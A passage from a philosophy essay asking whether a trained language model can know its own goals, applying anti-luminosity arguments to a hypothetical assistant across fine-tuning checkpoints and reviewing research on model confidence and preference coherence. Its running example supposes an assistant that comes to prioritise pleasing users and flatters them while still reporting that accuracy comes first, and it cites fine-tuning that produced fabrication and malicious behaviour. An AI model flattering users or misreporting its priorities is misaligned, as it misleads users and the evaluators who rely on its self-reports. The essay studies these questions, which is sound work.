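A defender of luminosity could also deny that the stricter requirement applies to self-knowledge. If feeling cold were simply a matter of concluding, after reflection, that one feels cold, the conclusion would have no underlying feeling to track, and the comparisons with barns and glasses would not apply. Srinivasan allows this reply but sees a drawback, which is that self-knowledge would no longer be knowledge of the ordinary kind. The reply would not help with the assistant either, because its users want to know about something that will affect how it treats them. A report that was correct merely because the assistant had settled on it would not tell them that.

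### What the belief is based on

Johnson, in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, accepts that the woman might go on believing that she feels cold after the feeling has stopped, but argues that she still knew she felt cold while she did. A possible error does not count against knowledge if it has a different basis, like the false rumour about the shop. Johnson argues that a true belief about one's own feelings is based on the feeling itself. When someone asks a man why he believes that he is in pain, the natural answer is "because I am". A false belief can't have that basis, because the feeling isn't there. The woman's mistake a millisecond later therefore has a different basis from her earlier true belief, even if she cannot tell the two cases apart.

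The view builds on Dorit Bar-On's work on avowals, statements such as "I want to go for a run" that express the state they mention. The view allows for some mistakes. For example, someone in a dentist's chair may be so tense that he believes he is in pain before the drill touches him. Johnson attributes such errors to a psychological malfunction and argues that they do not affect what people know when nothing has gone wrong.

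Williamson would presumably reply that the two bases are very similar, since feelings a millisecond apart are almost identical. Srinivasan calls the idea that the true and false beliefs have different bases an easy but unconvincing way out. Even if Johnson is right about knowledge, the number of errors stays the same. A listener would hear "I feel cold" on both sides of the boundary and could not tell which statement expressed knowledge. The assistant's reports may also not be grounded at all, in which case its goal cannot be their basis.

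### Judging and deliberating

Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, grants that the argument works for states such as feeling cold, but argues that mental events, such as judging that something is so, and mental processes, such as deliberating, may well be luminous. Someone can accept a claim as true or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. On this view, her act is a judgement partly because she takes herself to be judging.

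Deliberation works similarly. A man trying to find the quickest way home notes that the train takes 30 minutes and then that the bus takes an hour. If he has forgotten what he was trying to work out by the time he thinks about the bus, that thought is no longer part of his deliberation. A reviewer of the paper objected that people say things like "I spent five minutes staring at the map before I remembered that I was trying to figure out the quickest way home". Jenkins could reply that the man had stopped deliberating during those minutes.

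The cold-morning argument works only for conditions that fade too gradually to notice. According to Jenkins, judging does not fade like this, because the end of a conscious judgement is noticeable. Similarly, you can know you are seeing a flash of light even if you stop seeing it a moment later.

A different series of cases might revive the argument. Suppose someone repeatedly judges that a claim is true, but gradually slips into just saying the words to herself. If she could mistakenly think that she was still judging, her earlier beliefs that she was judging might be unsafe. Jenkins replies that if it seems to her just as it does when she judges, and she takes herself to be judging, there is no reason to deny that she is. Even if she doesn't really believe the claim, she may still be judging it true, because people can judge something without believing it. In an example from Christopher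 Peacocke, a woman judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions make it clear that she doesn't believe this.

That example preserves the luminosity of judgement, but only by letting us infer less about what guides someone's actions from what they judge. Peacocke's woman may know perfectly well what she has just judged and still not know what guides her when she hires people. If the assistant considers the matter and judges that accuracy comes first, even complete knowledge of that judgement would not settle whether it puts accuracy first when it acts.

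### Deciding what one intends

Intentions differ from feelings because people can settle what they intend by deciding. The idea has its roots in Gareth Evans's remark that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the world, not your own mind. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), Alex Byrne treats this as an inference from "there will be a third world war" to "I believe that there will be a third world war". Anyone who reasons from a premise believes it, so the conclusion is true whenever someone draws it, though the inference looks terrible because plenty of things happen that nobody believes will happen. The conclusion is true even if the belief is silly, such as belief in a fortune-teller's promise of a beautiful stranger. Byrne argues that beliefs formed this way are typically safe, but that doesn't guarantee that people can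 reach the conclusion whenever they believe the premise, as luminosity would require.

Richard Moran gives deliberation a larger role, holding that in central cases we know our own minds by making them up. This extends naturally to intention. If a friend asks what you intend to do this evening and you decide on the spot to cook, your decision makes "I'm going to cook" true. You don't look inward to find an intention that was already there. Elizabeth Anscombe had earlier separated intentions from predictions and connected intentional action with knowledge that does not come from observation. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) discusses both themes. She also saw no sharp divide between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" when people give them as reasons for what they are doing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its discussion of intention.

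Philosophers called agentialists trace self-knowledge to this kind of agency. According to *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018), they hold that people commit themselves to their attitudes by avowing them. The paper defends the rival view that self-knowledge rests on empirical evidence.

Suppose a user asks the assistant what it will do if she gets a fact wrong, and it answers that it will correct her. If giving the answer is a way of deciding, the assistant now intends to correct her, and its report is true. The report is also grounded, because a different decision would have produced a different answer. The assistant doesn't need to have found a hidden inner state and described it accurately for this to hold.

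The answer secures a present commitment, which may not last. People change their minds, and they also act against decisions they still hold. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) set out the view, held by a philosopher named Paul, that someone can intend to do something without believing that she will do it. For example, a smoker who has failed many times to quit could resolve to quit without believing that she will. In *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, Lam (2026) finds it hard to deny that people have beliefs about their own intentional actions that are warranted without observation, but examines separately whether the agentialist argument about attitudes can be extended to explain them. A model has the further problem that its answer will not affect its next conversation unless something carries the text over. Within the same conversation, the answer may influence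 later replies because the model reads it before writing them. Developers might train a model to act as it says, which would make its commitments more dependable.

Deciding is also a poor way to discover an intention that someone already has. Byrne and Boyle report a corresponding point about belief from Nishi Shah and David Velleman. If you want to know whether you already believe something, you should avoid investigating anew whether it is true, since that could change your mind. Likewise, if an evaluator asks the assistant what it was trying to do when it praised a weak essay, deciding now how to treat essays would not answer the question.

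Sincerely deciding to care about something is a poor way to find out about one's standing motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people explained their preference for a product by its quality. The products were all identical, and their relative positions apparently drove the choice. Wilson later accepted that the results apply only to unconscious influences, and that people do have privileged access to causes in their conscious minds. But the participants could not have made quality the cause of their choice by sincerely deciding to care about it. Similarly, an assistant can commit itself to accuracy in an answer while a preference for pleasing people, left over from training, still shapes what it writes.

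### Privileged access without luminosity

Some philosophers accept that few conditions are luminous and ask how much that matters. Berker thinks the argument fails, but points out that even if it worked, it would not rule out a weaker property. He calls a condition lustrous if anyone in it is in a position to believe with justification that they are in it. A justified belief can be false, as when someone has good reason to believe that a book is on his desk at home but a burglar has just taken it. Justification therefore does not require safety, and the woman might have good reason to believe that she feels cold whenever she does, and also for a few milliseconds afterwards, when the belief is false.

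Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, tries to keep more than this. On this account, people have authority about their minds if their beliefs about their own mental states are sound, at least in normal conditions. Williamson's argument does not threaten that authority, because when the woman cannot know that she feels cold, she may have no belief on the matter, and suspending judgement would be sensible. This defence depends on her being free not to answer, and an evaluator removes that freedom by making the assistant choose between "accuracy comes first" and "pleasing comes first".

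The argument does threaten the idea that we can always know our mental states. Merlo suggests that what people can know about their minds varies from moment to moment, but may always be enough to answer every ordinary question about them. He compares this to owning a very good weather station. When the wind speed is 12.43 miles per hour, the owner may be able to know that it is between 12.3 and 12.5 but not that it is between 12.4 and 12.6. Few people would say that the wind speed was hidden from her. Similarly, when the woman is not in a position to know that she feels cold, she may still be able to know that she feels "barely cold", which is a good answer to the question of how cold she feels.

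If feeling barely cold is a way of feeling cold, then knowing that she feels barely cold would tell her that she feels cold, which she cannot know. The answer therefore has to leave open whether she feels cold, for example by saying that she is somewhere around the edge of feeling cold. This version of the suggestion also applies to goals. An assistant whose priorities are almost evenly balanced might be unable to know that accuracy comes first but able to know that accuracy and pleasing people matter to it about equally.

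Merlo argues only that Williamson's argument is compatible with people always having such an answer available, not that they always do. He also shows that the argument implies a person can almost never know that the most specific description of her state of mind is true. That description would be false if her mind were different in any way, and in a very similar case she would be nearly as confident of it even though it was false. The same goes for slightly less specific descriptions. A woman who is freezing at dawn can know that she feels cold, but not exactly how cold she feels.

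## Does the argument apply to a trained network?

Srinivasan defends the disposition premise as a claim about creatures like us, and a language model is not obviously one of them. Applying her version of the argument to a trained network therefore goes beyond what she proposes.

### A thousand checkpoints

Let w be the weight the assistant gives to pleasing the user over being accurate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that fine-tuning on users' ratings slowly raises w from 0 to 1, and that the developers save 1,000 copies of the network, called checkpoints, with w rising by 0.001 from each to the next. The assistant has the goal "puts approval first" whenever w is at least 0.5, which is from checkpoint 500 onwards. At every checkpoint, someone asks it whether it puts approval first.

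Suppose the assistant at checkpoint 500 correctly believes that it does. Checkpoint 499 is almost the same network, so by the disposition premise it has some disposition to believe this too, and at checkpoint 499 the belief would be false. The true belief at checkpoint 500 is therefore unsafe, which means that it is not knowledge. The same reasoning gives a margin-for-error principle for the whole series: if the assistant knows at one checkpoint that it puts approval first, then it also puts approval first at the checkpoint before. If the goal were luminous, we could start at checkpoint 1,000 and work back one step at a time until we reached the original network, which would have to put approval first as well. But in that network w is 0. (The steps run backwards because the goal appears during training, whereas the feeling of cold disappears during the morning.)

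If the assistant formed the belief late, say at checkpoint 520, luminosity would still fail, because it would have had the goal for the previous twenty checkpoints without believing that it did.

The argument requires only that a model have a state that can be true or false and that guides what the model says about itself. The model need not have beliefs in exactly the way people do. Ren and colleagues measure belief by a model's steady answers to neutral questions, and belief in that sense would be enough.

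### Which cases are similar?

For Srinivasan, a case is a possible situation with a particular subject at a particular time, so two checkpoints can be similar cases even if we count them as different models. Neighbouring checkpoints are also close in the sense that matters for safety, because if the developers had stopped training one step earlier, users would now be talking to checkpoint 499.

Rewording a question can change the assistant's answer, but it doesn't change w. At checkpoint 700, w is 0.7 however the evaluator phrases the question, so a "yes" is true under any wording. Wording matters more near the boundary. Suppose checkpoint 499 correctly answers "no" to the question it gets, but would have answered "yes" if the question had been worded slightly differently. Then the "yes" at checkpoint 500 is unsafe, even though no neighbouring checkpoint gave a false answer.

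The wording of an instruction can greatly change how often a model asks for help. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to answer a question only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to ask for help. With the first wording, Google's Gemma 3 27B asked for help on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% beyond that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma asked for help on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

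Models also usually pick their words at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the network assigns, so the same network can answer "yes" to a question and then "no" to the same question. This lets us measure the disposition in the disposition premise, by treating the probability that checkpoint 499 says "yes" as its disposition to say so. But Srinivasan notes that someone who comes to believe something against terrible odds may have no disposition to believe it in very similar circumstances. The same would be true of a "yes" that had one chance in a million, so for networks the premise is best read as covering answers with a substantial probability.

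Another of her remarks makes the premise hard to test on people. She says that whether two situations count as "very similar" depends partly on what the thinker is disposed to believe, so if the thinker has a disposition in one situation and completely lacks it in the other, that helps to make them dissimilar. On that reading, the premise could hardly turn out false. With networks, we can test it by measuring how far apart two checkpoints are before looking at their self-reports.

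### Smooth probabilities and sudden words

A network's probabilities generally vary smoothly with its weights and internal state, so a small enough change in the network changes them only slightly. The chosen word can still change suddenly. If the software always picks the most probable word, a "yes" at 50.1% becomes a "no" when the probability of "yes" falls to 49.9%. One changed word can then alter everything that follows, because each word the model produces becomes part of its input. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the share of outputs that match word for word can fall from most of them to none while the probabilities at each position change far less.

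A sudden switch of this kind doesn't make the goal luminous. Suppose the assistant outputs "no" at checkpoint 499 and "yes" at checkpoint 500, but the probability of "yes" barely changes between them. If that probability reflects the assistant's confidence, then at checkpoint 499 it is almost as confident of something false as it is of something true at checkpoint 500. Henrietta is in the same situation when the glass is 49% empty. The assistant would meet the stricter safety requirement only if its confidence also jumped.

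Trained networks have places where something close to this happens. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment that gradually moved a model's internal state from the one produced by one prompt to the one produced by another. Over most of the path, small changes hardly affected the output, but at certain boundaries they affected it a great deal. Untrained networks had no such stable regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and with model size.

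Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) call these regions basins in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. A model's layers pull nearby internal states together within a basin and push states in different basins apart. When the researchers shifted a Llama model's internal state from English towards Chinese, its most probable next word stayed English throughout one basin and became Chinese in the next. They also found basins for refusing and complying. Shifting the state into the refusal basin at a single word was enough to make a model refuse a harmless request.

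Inside a basin, the disposition premise looks very secure, because the layers remove small differences between states before they can affect the answer. The premise could fail at the edge of a basin, where two nearly identical networks might fall on different sides and give confident, opposite answers. For such a jump to make the goal luminous, the edge between "yes" and "no" would have to lie exactly at w = 0.5. Training shapes the basins, and there is no obvious reason for it to put an edge there. Finlayson and colleagues found that the English basin is much larger than the Chinese and Greek ones, and English was the model's main language in training. So where an edge lies may depend on what makes up most of a model's training data.

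### How steep is a cliff?

The clearest measurements of a threshold in a model's confidence come from an earlier experiment. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it the answer of a made-up second model, which had supposedly chosen the other latitude, and told it how accurate that model was. Gemma made its final choice without seeing its first answer. The researchers had measured its confidence in that first answer from the probabilities it gave to the two options.

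Below a certain level of confidence, Gemma nearly always gave way to the advice, and above that level it abruptly resisted. The level at which it changed its answer half the time was 0.77 when the adviser was supposedly 50% accurate, 0.92 at 60% and 0.96 at 70%. A curve of the following form fitted the results much better than a straight line:

P = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

Here P is the probability that Gemma changes its answer, x is its initial confidence, a is the highest value P can reach, and c is the midpoint of the fall. The steepness b was between −11.8 and −18.5. The researchers call the drops "cliff-like", but the formula implies a steep slope, with P falling from 90% to 10% of its maximum as confidence rises by about 0.24 to 0.37.

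The slope also varies with the prompt, and the threshold is in the wrong place. When there are only two options, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information, yet Gemma, given such advice, usually changed its answer when its confidence was below 0.77. When it received no advice and its first answer was still hidden, how often it changed its answer fell in a straight line as confidence rose. The same model can therefore have a fairly sharp threshold in one setting and none in another.

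When Kumaran and colleagues later let models decline to answer questions, the changes were more gradual. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, and a rise of ten percentage points in confidence made it about twelve points less likely to decline. Giving the model an explicit threshold did not make it switch there. When the instructions set the threshold at 46%, GPT-4o was still as likely to decline as to answer at 80% confidence. The researchers also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B by adding to its internal state a pattern that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. The rate of declining fell smoothly from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

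These experiments test confidence about facts such as latitudes, and confidence about one's own goals might behave differently. But the results support the disposition premise for most of the range, and where they show something like a sharp drop in confidence, its position depends on the wording of the prompt. A defender of luminosity needs a drop that stays at w = 0.5 regardless of the wording.

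### When training itself jumps

The checkpoint example assumes that w rises evenly, which may not happen in real training. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a small model after every step of fine-tuning and reports that the model's behaviour jumped on some test sentences and drifted on others. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, also affected whether the behaviour jumped or drifted. On one sentence, the model drifted at one rate and jumped when the rate was 50% higher. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a capability may also appear suddenly even though the mechanisms behind it developed gradually.

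Other networks change internally without any visible jump in behaviour. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed four models through fine-tuning. Three of them kept refusing only about 2–3% of harmful requests, with no clear transition, although their internal representations had reorganised substantially. The fourth, which had already been trained to follow instructions, ended up refusing between 8% and 40%.

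Suppose that w jumped from 0.3 to 0.7 in one step. The developers would then have no checkpoint close to the boundary, and the argument would give no reason to doubt what the assistant said at either value. The assistant would be in the same position as the woman at dawn. A lower learning rate might have produced networks in between, but someone would have had to choose that rate in advance, so those networks seem less close than the one the developers would have had by stopping a step earlier.

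Even if a model's goal changes in jumps, luminosity also requires its belief about the goal to change at the same moment. *Emergent Misalignment* tracked two kinds of bad behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint of its fine-tuning. On medical data, the model's tendency to make things up rose sharply early on, and malicious behaviour followed about 18 to 22 checkpoints later. On mathematical data, the model made things up but did not become malicious. If two effects of the same training can appear that far apart, a goal and the model's belief that it has that goal could too, unless something connects them.

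### A program that prints its goal

The argument does not apply to some systems. One example is a short program with a variable called GOAL, which holds either "accuracy" or "approval", and a command that prints the variable's contents. GOAL has no intermediate values, and the printout changes exactly when GOAL does. If the program can know anything, holding "approval" in GOAL is a luminous condition for it.

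This doesn't give the program access to the goal its behaviour serves. Suppose it picks its replies with a scoring rule that never reads GOAL and that the developers keep adjusting in response to users' ratings. The program could then keep printing "accuracy" while its replies flattered users.

Connecting the variable to the behaviour would help but wouldn't solve the problem. If GOAL decided which of two scoring rules the program follows, the developers would still have to make sure that the rule they labelled "accuracy" favours accurate replies, and it may do so more or less strongly. The program would be luminous about which rule it was following but not about what that rule tends to bring about. The refusal and compliance basins may be the nearest thing to such a variable in a real network, but the basin that a state falls into affects a particular reply, while the balance between pleasing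 people and being accurate shows only over many conversations.

### Halpern's robot

Under a standard way of modelling knowledge in computer science, every system resembles this program. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern divides each possible world into an objective part, such as the amount of sugar in a cup of coffee, and a subjective part, which is the agent's local state. An agent cannot distinguish between worlds in which it has the same local state. It reports a statement only if the statement is true in every plausible world that shares the agent's current local state.

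The agent can then always report its own local state, since by definition that state is the same in all those worlds. If it reports something, it also reports that it reports it. This is the KK principle, which Williamson rejects, with "reports" in place of "knows".

Halpern illustrates the model with a robot that tastes coffee. Its sensor reads in steps of ten grains of sugar and can be off by up to four grains, so for a cup with n grains the reading lies between (n − 4)/10 and (n + 4)/10, both rounded down. A cup with 16 grains can give a reading of 1 or 2, but a cup with 15 can only give 1. So if the cup has 16 grains and the sensor reads 2, a robot that knows how its sensor works can rule out 15. Williamson, by contrast, assumes that someone looking at a crowd of exactly n people does not know that there are not n − 1.

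The robot's belief is safe because Halpern puts a hard limit on the sensor's error. If the sensor could easily have been off by five grains, a cup with 15 grains could also have given a reading of 2, and the belief would have been unsafe. Halpern also assumes perfect introspection without explaining how a system achieves it. Halpern calls this a strong requirement and says very little of the treatment of vagueness depends on it.

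For a trained network, whether the assistant counts as knowing w depends on what we include in the local state. If we include all the network's weights, and they determine the value of w, then the assistant "knows" w by definition, even if it always gives the wrong answer when asked. Knowledge in this sense is information that an ideal observer could work out from the network. To learn anything about self-reports, we have to restrict the local state to what the assistant can use when it answers.

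Suppose the assistant has an internal estimate of w that is never off by more than 0.05, and that it always knows the estimate. It says "yes, I put approval first" if and only if every value of w within 0.05 of the estimate is at least 0.5, so the estimate has to be at least 0.55. When w is 0.6, the lowest possible estimate is 0.55, so the assistant is certain to say "yes". When w is 0.58, the estimate could be as low as 0.53. With an estimate that low, the assistant can't rule out that w is only 0.48, so it doesn't say "yes", even though it does put approval first.

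Halpern proves the general result for someone judging whether a man is tall. If their estimate of his height is always within α/2 of the truth, they are guaranteed to say "yes" only when his height is at least the threshold plus α. Here the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so a "yes" is guaranteed only from 0.6. At checkpoints 500 to 599, the goal is therefore present but the assistant is not guaranteed to report it. How often it would fail to report the goal depends on how its errors are distributed.

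In Williamson's model of vagueness, a statement is clearly true if it is true in every world within some distance α. Halpern shows that in the height example, the clear cases begin at exactly the same point in Halpern's model and Williamson's. The models differ on whether an agent always knows its own local state, but knowing the estimate perfectly does not bring it any closer to w.

### What the assistant can draw on

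A network may lack even what this robot has, an estimate of w that it can use in its answers. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Agolli (2026) distinguishes three things that Halpern's notion of a local state treats as one. A system contains a piece of information if someone examining its internal states could in principle recover it. It uses the information if the information shapes which conclusions it reaches and which it keeps when challenged. The information is available for self-assessment if it shapes the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

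Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues as evidence that models contain more than they can report. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect a model's wrong answers from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model itself scored 0.74. They also found that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one, so a model doesn't use everything it contains. Agolli points to the threshold at which Gemma stops giving way to advice as evidence of what a model does use.

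Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma 3 27B's internal state just before it answered a question, and used that state to predict two measures of confidence: the probability the model gave its answer, and the confidence it later stated in words. The internal state accounted for up to 58% of the variation in the first measure and 39% in the second. Across the models they tested, the two measures were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers conclude that both measures capture only part of the information in a richer internal state, whereas Halpern's model assumes perfect introspection, which would capture all of it.

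Agolli is cautious about such findings. They concern whether answers are correct, and the classifiers work poorly on new sets of questions. But Agolli's argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning behind an answer was sound. No study has yet established that a current model relies on such a signal when it keeps a conclusion but cannot consult it when it assesses itself. Agolli does use an invented set of a thousand cases to show that such a system could do worse by always following its self-assessment.

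The distinction applies to the assistant. It contains w, since a developer could work out the value by studying the network closely enough, and it uses w whenever it chooses between a pleasing reply and an accurate one. But w may still be unavailable to the assistant when someone asks what it prioritizes.

If w is not available, the assistant may repeat what its training examples taught it to say. Suppose it answers "accuracy comes first" at all 1,000 checkpoints. The answer is true up to checkpoint 499 and false from checkpoint 500 on, even at checkpoint 950, where w is 0.95. At checkpoint 100 the belief behind the answer passes the safety test, because the assistant holds the same belief at neighbouring checkpoints and it is true there too. But knowledge also requires grounding, which this report lacks.

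Srinivasan's argument therefore describes the best case for a self-report. If the report follows the goal closely, the argument rules out the assistant's knowledge only when w is near 0.5. An ungrounded report can be false at any value of w.

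## Is there always a fact about what a model's goal is?

The thousand checkpoints had a sharp boundary only because the example set one, at a weight w of 0.5 on pleasing the user. Real users don't set a boundary when they ask whether an assistant puts pleasing people first. If their question has no right answer, the assistant can't get it wrong, and there is no fact that it fails to know.

The question could be hard for three reasons. There may be a sharp boundary that the assistant cannot locate. The phrase "puts pleasing people first" may be too vague to settle whether it applies to an assistant whose w is 0.55. Or the assistant may have no single w, because it flatters people who show it their poems and bluntly corrects people who show it their accounts.

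### Vague words

Some would say that an assistant with a w of 0.55 "puts pleasing people first", since pleasing has the larger weight. Others would reserve the phrase for an assistant that almost always gives pleasing priority. Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism, the view that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, the phrase starts to apply at an exact value of w, perhaps 0.537. People's use of the phrase fixes that value, but slightly different usage would have put it at 0.536, and nobody would have noticed. Someone who guessed the right value would therefore be right by luck. Epistemicism preserves the rule that every statement is either true or false, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that loose habits of speech could fix a boundary to three decimal places.

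If epistemicism is right, an assistant that could read its own w perfectly might still not know whether it puts pleasing people first. It could accurately report that it leans slightly towards pleasing people and doesn't know whether that is enough to count as putting it first.

The main alternative is that statements about the middle range are neither true nor false. This affects the argument against luminosity, because it raises the question of whether a nearby belief can destroy knowledge by being untrue without being false. Srinivasan thinks it can. Her safety condition requires the belief to be true in every similar case where the thinker holds it, whereas Vogel's requires only that it not be false in any of them.

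Suppose that "puts approval first" is false of the assistant up to checkpoint 450, neither true nor false from 451 to 549, and true from 550. At checkpoint 550 the assistant correctly believes that it puts approval first, but it could easily have believed the same at 549. Under Srinivasan's condition, it therefore does not know at 550 that it puts approval first. Under Vogel's condition, it may know, because the belief would not have been false at 549. If it never held the belief at checkpoint 450 or earlier, then under Vogel's condition it could know at every checkpoint from 550 on that it puts approval first.

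Vogel supports the weaker condition with the example of a baseball umpire who is right about every pitch that a television replay can settle. Occasionally the umpire calls "ball" on a pitch too close to call even on replay. It seems to Vogel that the umpire still knows about all the clear cases. Srinivasan disagrees, and sympathises with a pitcher who complains that the umpire was mistaken to call a ball when the pitch wasn't one, even if nobody could blame the umpire.

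Another of Vogel's own examples favours Srinivasan. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline red ones. Someone draws a chip at random. Before seeing it, you believe that it will be red, and it turns out to be perfectly red. Vogel agrees that you didn't know it would be red, although your belief could not easily have been false. Srinivasan adds the case of someone on a hallucinogenic drug who points at a real tollbooth and says "that's a tollbooth". She could easily have been pointing at a hallucination, in which case "that" would have referred to nothing and her belief would arguably have been neither true nor false. Intuitively, she doesn't know that it's a tollbooth either.

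The colour chips may be weaker evidence than they seem, because you form your belief without looking at the chip, and Vogel could say that this is why you lack knowledge. The umpire, by contrast, watches every pitch. An assistant is like the umpire if its answer depends on w, and like the person guessing about the chip if it repeats a trained answer.

Srinivasan cites work by John Hawthorne and Elia Zardini on how indeterminacy affects the argument. A defender could claim only that thinkers can always know that a condition holds when it definitely holds. Vogel's condition allows this, but the defence fails if an evaluator asks whether the assistant *definitely* puts approval first. At checkpoint 549 that is simply false, so a "yes" at 550 is unsafe even by Vogel's standard. The defender could answer that "definitely" is vague too, but then the same dispute arises about borderline cases of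 "definitely".

If the phrase does leave the matter open, "I don't know" would be misleading, because it suggests a hidden fact. It would be better for the assistant to say that it gives about equal weight to pleasing people and being accurate, and that whether this counts as putting people first depends on what the user means. An evaluator who needs a yes or no can define the phrase by a cut-off such as 50%, and then the only remaining difficulty is whether the assistant can tell which side of the cut-off it falls on.

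### What gives a model goals?

Defining the phrase doesn't help if the assistant has no stable tendency for it to describe. Whether such an assistant has a goal depends on what goals are. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe interpretationism, the view that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, trace it to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour as a whole shows the right patterns, whatever its internal states.

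Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. The approach suits the view that a model's goal is whatever its behaviour is organised to bring about. But as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, you can make sense of any behaviour if you attribute strange enough beliefs and desires. An assistant that praises every essay might want to please people, or it might want only to be accurate and believe that every essay is brilliant. To choose between these interpretations, an interpreter has to assume that the assistant is roughly rational and believes roughly what its evidence supports. If two interpretations still fit equally well, an interpretationist has no further fact to appeal to.

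Andrews (2026) explains a mathematical version of this problem in *Revealed Rationality*. Economists have theorems showing that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, those choices maximise some utility function, which gives each option a numerical score. But many different utility functions usually fit the same finite set of choices. Someone can also choose consistently in pursuit of a bad goal.

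Rival accounts hold that having beliefs or goals depends on what is inside the system. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that an internal state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. By this test, a network trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because its internal states do their job whenever they improve its predictions, whether or not they are true. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness can change this. On a similar account of goals, whether a state counts as a goal would depend on its role in training as well as its present effects. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* instead gives priority to behavior, arguing that internal representations alone are not enough to establish what a system believes or wants.

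The two approaches can give different answers about a disorganised model. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a model's internal states might meet every standard for representing the world while its behaviour is too disorganised for it to count as having beliefs and desires. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being arational, like a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply. Similarly, a model with clashing preferences might have conflicting goals, or it might have no goals in that area.

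### How coherent are models' preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted the choices with the equation

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ, the standard normal curve, converts the gap into a probability. The larger the model, the better the equation predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities also changed little across seven languages, paraphrases, misspellings and long stretches of unrelated computer code.

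Apparent inconsistencies in a model's choices sometimes make sense. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers conclude that the model picks the first option when it is indifferent between the two.

These results are good evidence that large models' answers to such questions have a stable order, but the order may depend on how a model reads the question. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model might read "which state of the world would you prefer?" as a question about which of two pieces of news is more welcome, rather than about whom it would save. The implied values of the lives become considerably more equal when the model is told explicitly that the people in the option it doesn't choose will die.

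Checking for cycles is also a lenient test, because a model's choices can fail to fit a single ranking without forming a cycle. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If these choices came from a single ranking with independent random noise, the model should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports that models including GPT-4o preferred tradition to conformity 70% of the time and conformity to stimulation 80% of the time, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. The paper calls this a cycle, though strictly it is a tie that a single noisy ranking still can't explain.

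*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this stricter test to seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders. The violations were too large for a single ranking to explain in nearly every combination of model and task, and they remained significant when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

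Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent by itself. To see how this could produce a cycle, imagine an assistant that uses one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

- accuracy, pleasing, brevity
- pleasing, brevity, accuracy
- brevity, accuracy, pleasing

Suppose a model chooses accuracy over pleasing the user two times out of three, pleasing the user over brevity just as often, and brevity over accuracy just as often. Each pair has a clear winner, but there is no good answer to which of the three the model puts first overall.

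The researchers fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and calculated the effective number of rankings in each, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight. On the car dilemmas it was 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, 1.93 for the older Gemma 3 12B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.89 is best read as "many", because the method could find no more than five rankings and recovered five less reliably than four. Mixtures usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

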